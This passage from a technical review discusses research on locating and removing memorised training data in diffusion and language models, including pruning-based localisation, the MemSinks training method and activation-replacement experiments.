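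They then found 100 embeddings for a single image, each starting from random numbers, and ran both pruning methods on all of them. They measured the agreement between two selections by dividing the number of weights in both by the number in either. For Wanda, agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was above 0.8 in every layer except the first, but this is inflated because a layer in which NeMo selected nothing counts as perfect agreement. The selections for one image agreed about as well as selections for 100 different memorised images, so the methods weren't finding weights particular to that image.

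Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation in these models is not local, but their evidence against the two methods is stronger than their evidence against locality. Both methods choose weights by how strongly they respond to the embedding. Because the 100 embeddings were far apart, the methods would probably have selected different weights for them even if one fixed set of weights held the image. NeMo also searches only where the text enters the model, so it may cut the path from the prompt to the image and leave the image stored elsewhere.

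Fine-tuning the whole model on surrogate images, with many optimised embeddings as triggers, reduced successful copying to 2% in version 1.4 without lowering image quality. A global change can therefore work, at least against the kind of attack used in training, but a better-chosen local change might also work.

The same test design could be used on language models. An experimenter could find several prompts that lead to the same passage, run a localisation method on each, and compare the weights it selects with those it selects for other passages. The diffusion-model percentages don't transfer, because a diffusion model receives the same embedding at every step and refines a whole image, while a language model writes one token at a time and each correct token makes the next more likely. Optimised embeddings would also need a new control, since a few freely chosen vectors might be enough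 to make a language model write a short passage that wasn't in its training data. Huang and colleagues used altered prompts, which are closer to what a user could type, but they compared the model's outputs, not the weights selected for each prompt.

### Giving memorised text a place during training

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, argue that searching for memorised text after training often fails because ordinary training does not store it separately. They trained models on short children's stories, where 20,000 stories appeared once and 100 appeared 128 times. In a second version, the repeated stories ended in random tokens, like canaries. They used integrated gradients and pruning to find and switch off the neurons responsible for memorisation.

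Removing the repeated natural stories harmed the model's predictions on new stories more than removing the random strings did. Integrated gradients worked very well on the random strings but poorly on the natural text. Results from canaries and planted numbers may therefore make ordinary memorised prose look easier to isolate than it is. However, some of this harm is expected, because the repeated stories also taught the model something useful about stories in general, and models trained with them did better on new ones. The fairest comparison for a model after removal is therefore a model that never saw the repetitions.

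Ghosal and colleagues support their argument with a proof for a simplified linear network. In that network, gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, and fitting a memorised example by adjusting features that already serve general prediction requires smaller weights than building separate features. The proof makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it for a transformer.

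The experimenters first tried to force a separation by letting repeated text update only certain neurons and all other text update only the rest. This made the model worse at predicting new text, and switching off the neurons reserved for repeated text made it worse still, because the other neurons had learned to work alongside them. Switching them off did harm even though the experimenters knew exactly which neurons the repeated text had updated. In a test such as DEL, worse predictions on other text therefore do not prove that a method identified the wrong neurons.

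Their solution, MemSinks, keeps 70% of the MLP neurons active for every text and reserves the other 30% as "sinks". Each text has an identifier that always switches on the same subset of sinks, 30% of them in the main experiment. General patterns recur in many texts, so the shared neurons keep learning them. Details specific to one text tend to fade from the shared neurons between repetitions, but they can build up in that text's sinks because fewer other texts update them. After training, the developer switches off all the sinks. Maini and colleagues had earlier reserved neurons for particular images in a similar way.

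On the children's stories, switching off the sinks raised the loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about 66% of its value in a model that had not memorised them. The model still predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Ghosal and colleagues then trained a 360-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens and a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 2 billion, mostly web text with some repeated stories. The method closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, again without harming predictions on new ones.

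The shared neurons evidently kept part of the memory. MemSinks also requires the developer to recognise repeated texts before training and give every copy the same identifier. It still worked when identifiers were inconsistent 10% of the time, but much less well at 50%. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could still extract the text, and 2 billion tokens is a very small training run for a language model. MemSinks cannot help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

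MemSinks could still improve the tests. A model trained with it is a more natural test case than INJ, because its memories formed during pre-training and their locations are partly known. An experimenter could keep a text's own sinks switched on, run Hard Concrete or integrated gradients, and check whether the method selects those sinks more often than the sinks of other texts.

### Memorised errors that reuse ordinary computation

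Memorisation can sometimes be separated from general ability even when the two share neurons. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on two synthetic tasks in which 5% of the answers were wrong. One was adding four-digit numbers, and the other was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", which the model could do by first working out who the mentor is.

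The addition model learned to add before it memorised. By step 4,000 it gave the correct sum even for the examples with wrong answers, and it started to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000. After memorising them, it still computed the correct sums in its intermediate layers. Du and colleagues decoded its intermediate vectors as if they were final outputs. Partway through the model, the decoded digit matched the first digit of the correct sum about 50% of the time and that of the memorised answer about 10% of the time. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

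The question-answering model used information identifying the mentor even for memorised wrong answers, which became less likely when Du and colleagues removed that information from the intermediate vectors. A simple lookup from question to answer would not need that information. Disabling important attention heads usually harmed correct reasoning more than it harmed memorised answers, which suggests that the model had spread the cues for each memory over several tokens.

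One neuron in the addition model shows how such sharing can work. The model had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which should be 7564. Before memorisation, the neuron's activation on this sum was 2.07, and it also responded to many other sums in the same range. Afterwards, its activation on this sum was 0.18, but its broad pattern of responses to other sums was largely the same. Deleting the neuron would remove its contribution to ordinary addition along with the memorised answer.

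Restoring earlier activations is more precise. When Du and colleagues replaced the activations of the higher MLP layers with those from a checkpoint that had not yet memorised the errors, recall of the wrong answers fell sharply and accuracy on new sums did not suffer. The same neurons were involved in recalling the wrong answers and solving new sums, but memorisation had changed only a small part of what they did, so the replacement had a selective effect.

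This worked because the model had learned to add before it memorised the errors. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiment with natural stories, the losses on repeated and new stories fell together, so no checkpoint had the full general ability without the memories. A control model trained for just as long without the memorised text, like Huang and colleagues', would be a better source of replacement activations.

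### Useful without being exact

The best reply to the failed tests is that localisation can be useful even if the memory has no exact location. Suppose that the correct next token in a memorised passage scores 6 points higher than the next-best token, and that each of 1,000 weights adds 0.01 to this lead. Deleting all of them reduces the lead by 10, so recall fails. If each weight adds only 0.0005 to the lead on control text, deleting them reduces that lead by 0.5, and most predictions stay the same. The effect is selective, but no single weight stores the passage, and a different 1,000 weights might have worked equally well.

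Layer swaps and the K-FAC edit each had a selective effect without identifying a single layer that held the memorised items. Such results are good reason to call a method useful, but not to conclude that the memorised items were in the weights it changed.

Finding the exact location doesn't guarantee a useful result either, as the forced separation in the children's stories showed. A developer who wants a model to stop reciting a passage needs evidence that recall fails under many prompts and that the model can still handle control text. A researcher who claims to have found where the passage is stored needs more, such as a method that has passed a test with planted memories and identifies the same weights from different prompts.

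According to Chang and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* even claims that the success of an edit is uncorrelated with the quality of the localisation. Hakimi and colleagues' neuron edits suppressed passages far better than deleting the same neurons did, which shows that success can vary while the location stays the same. Chang and colleagues chose deletion for DEL because it gives the experimenter little freedom to create new behaviour. Even deletion can succeed in the wrong place by damaging the whole model, as it did when Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed random attention heads from GPT-2-XL.
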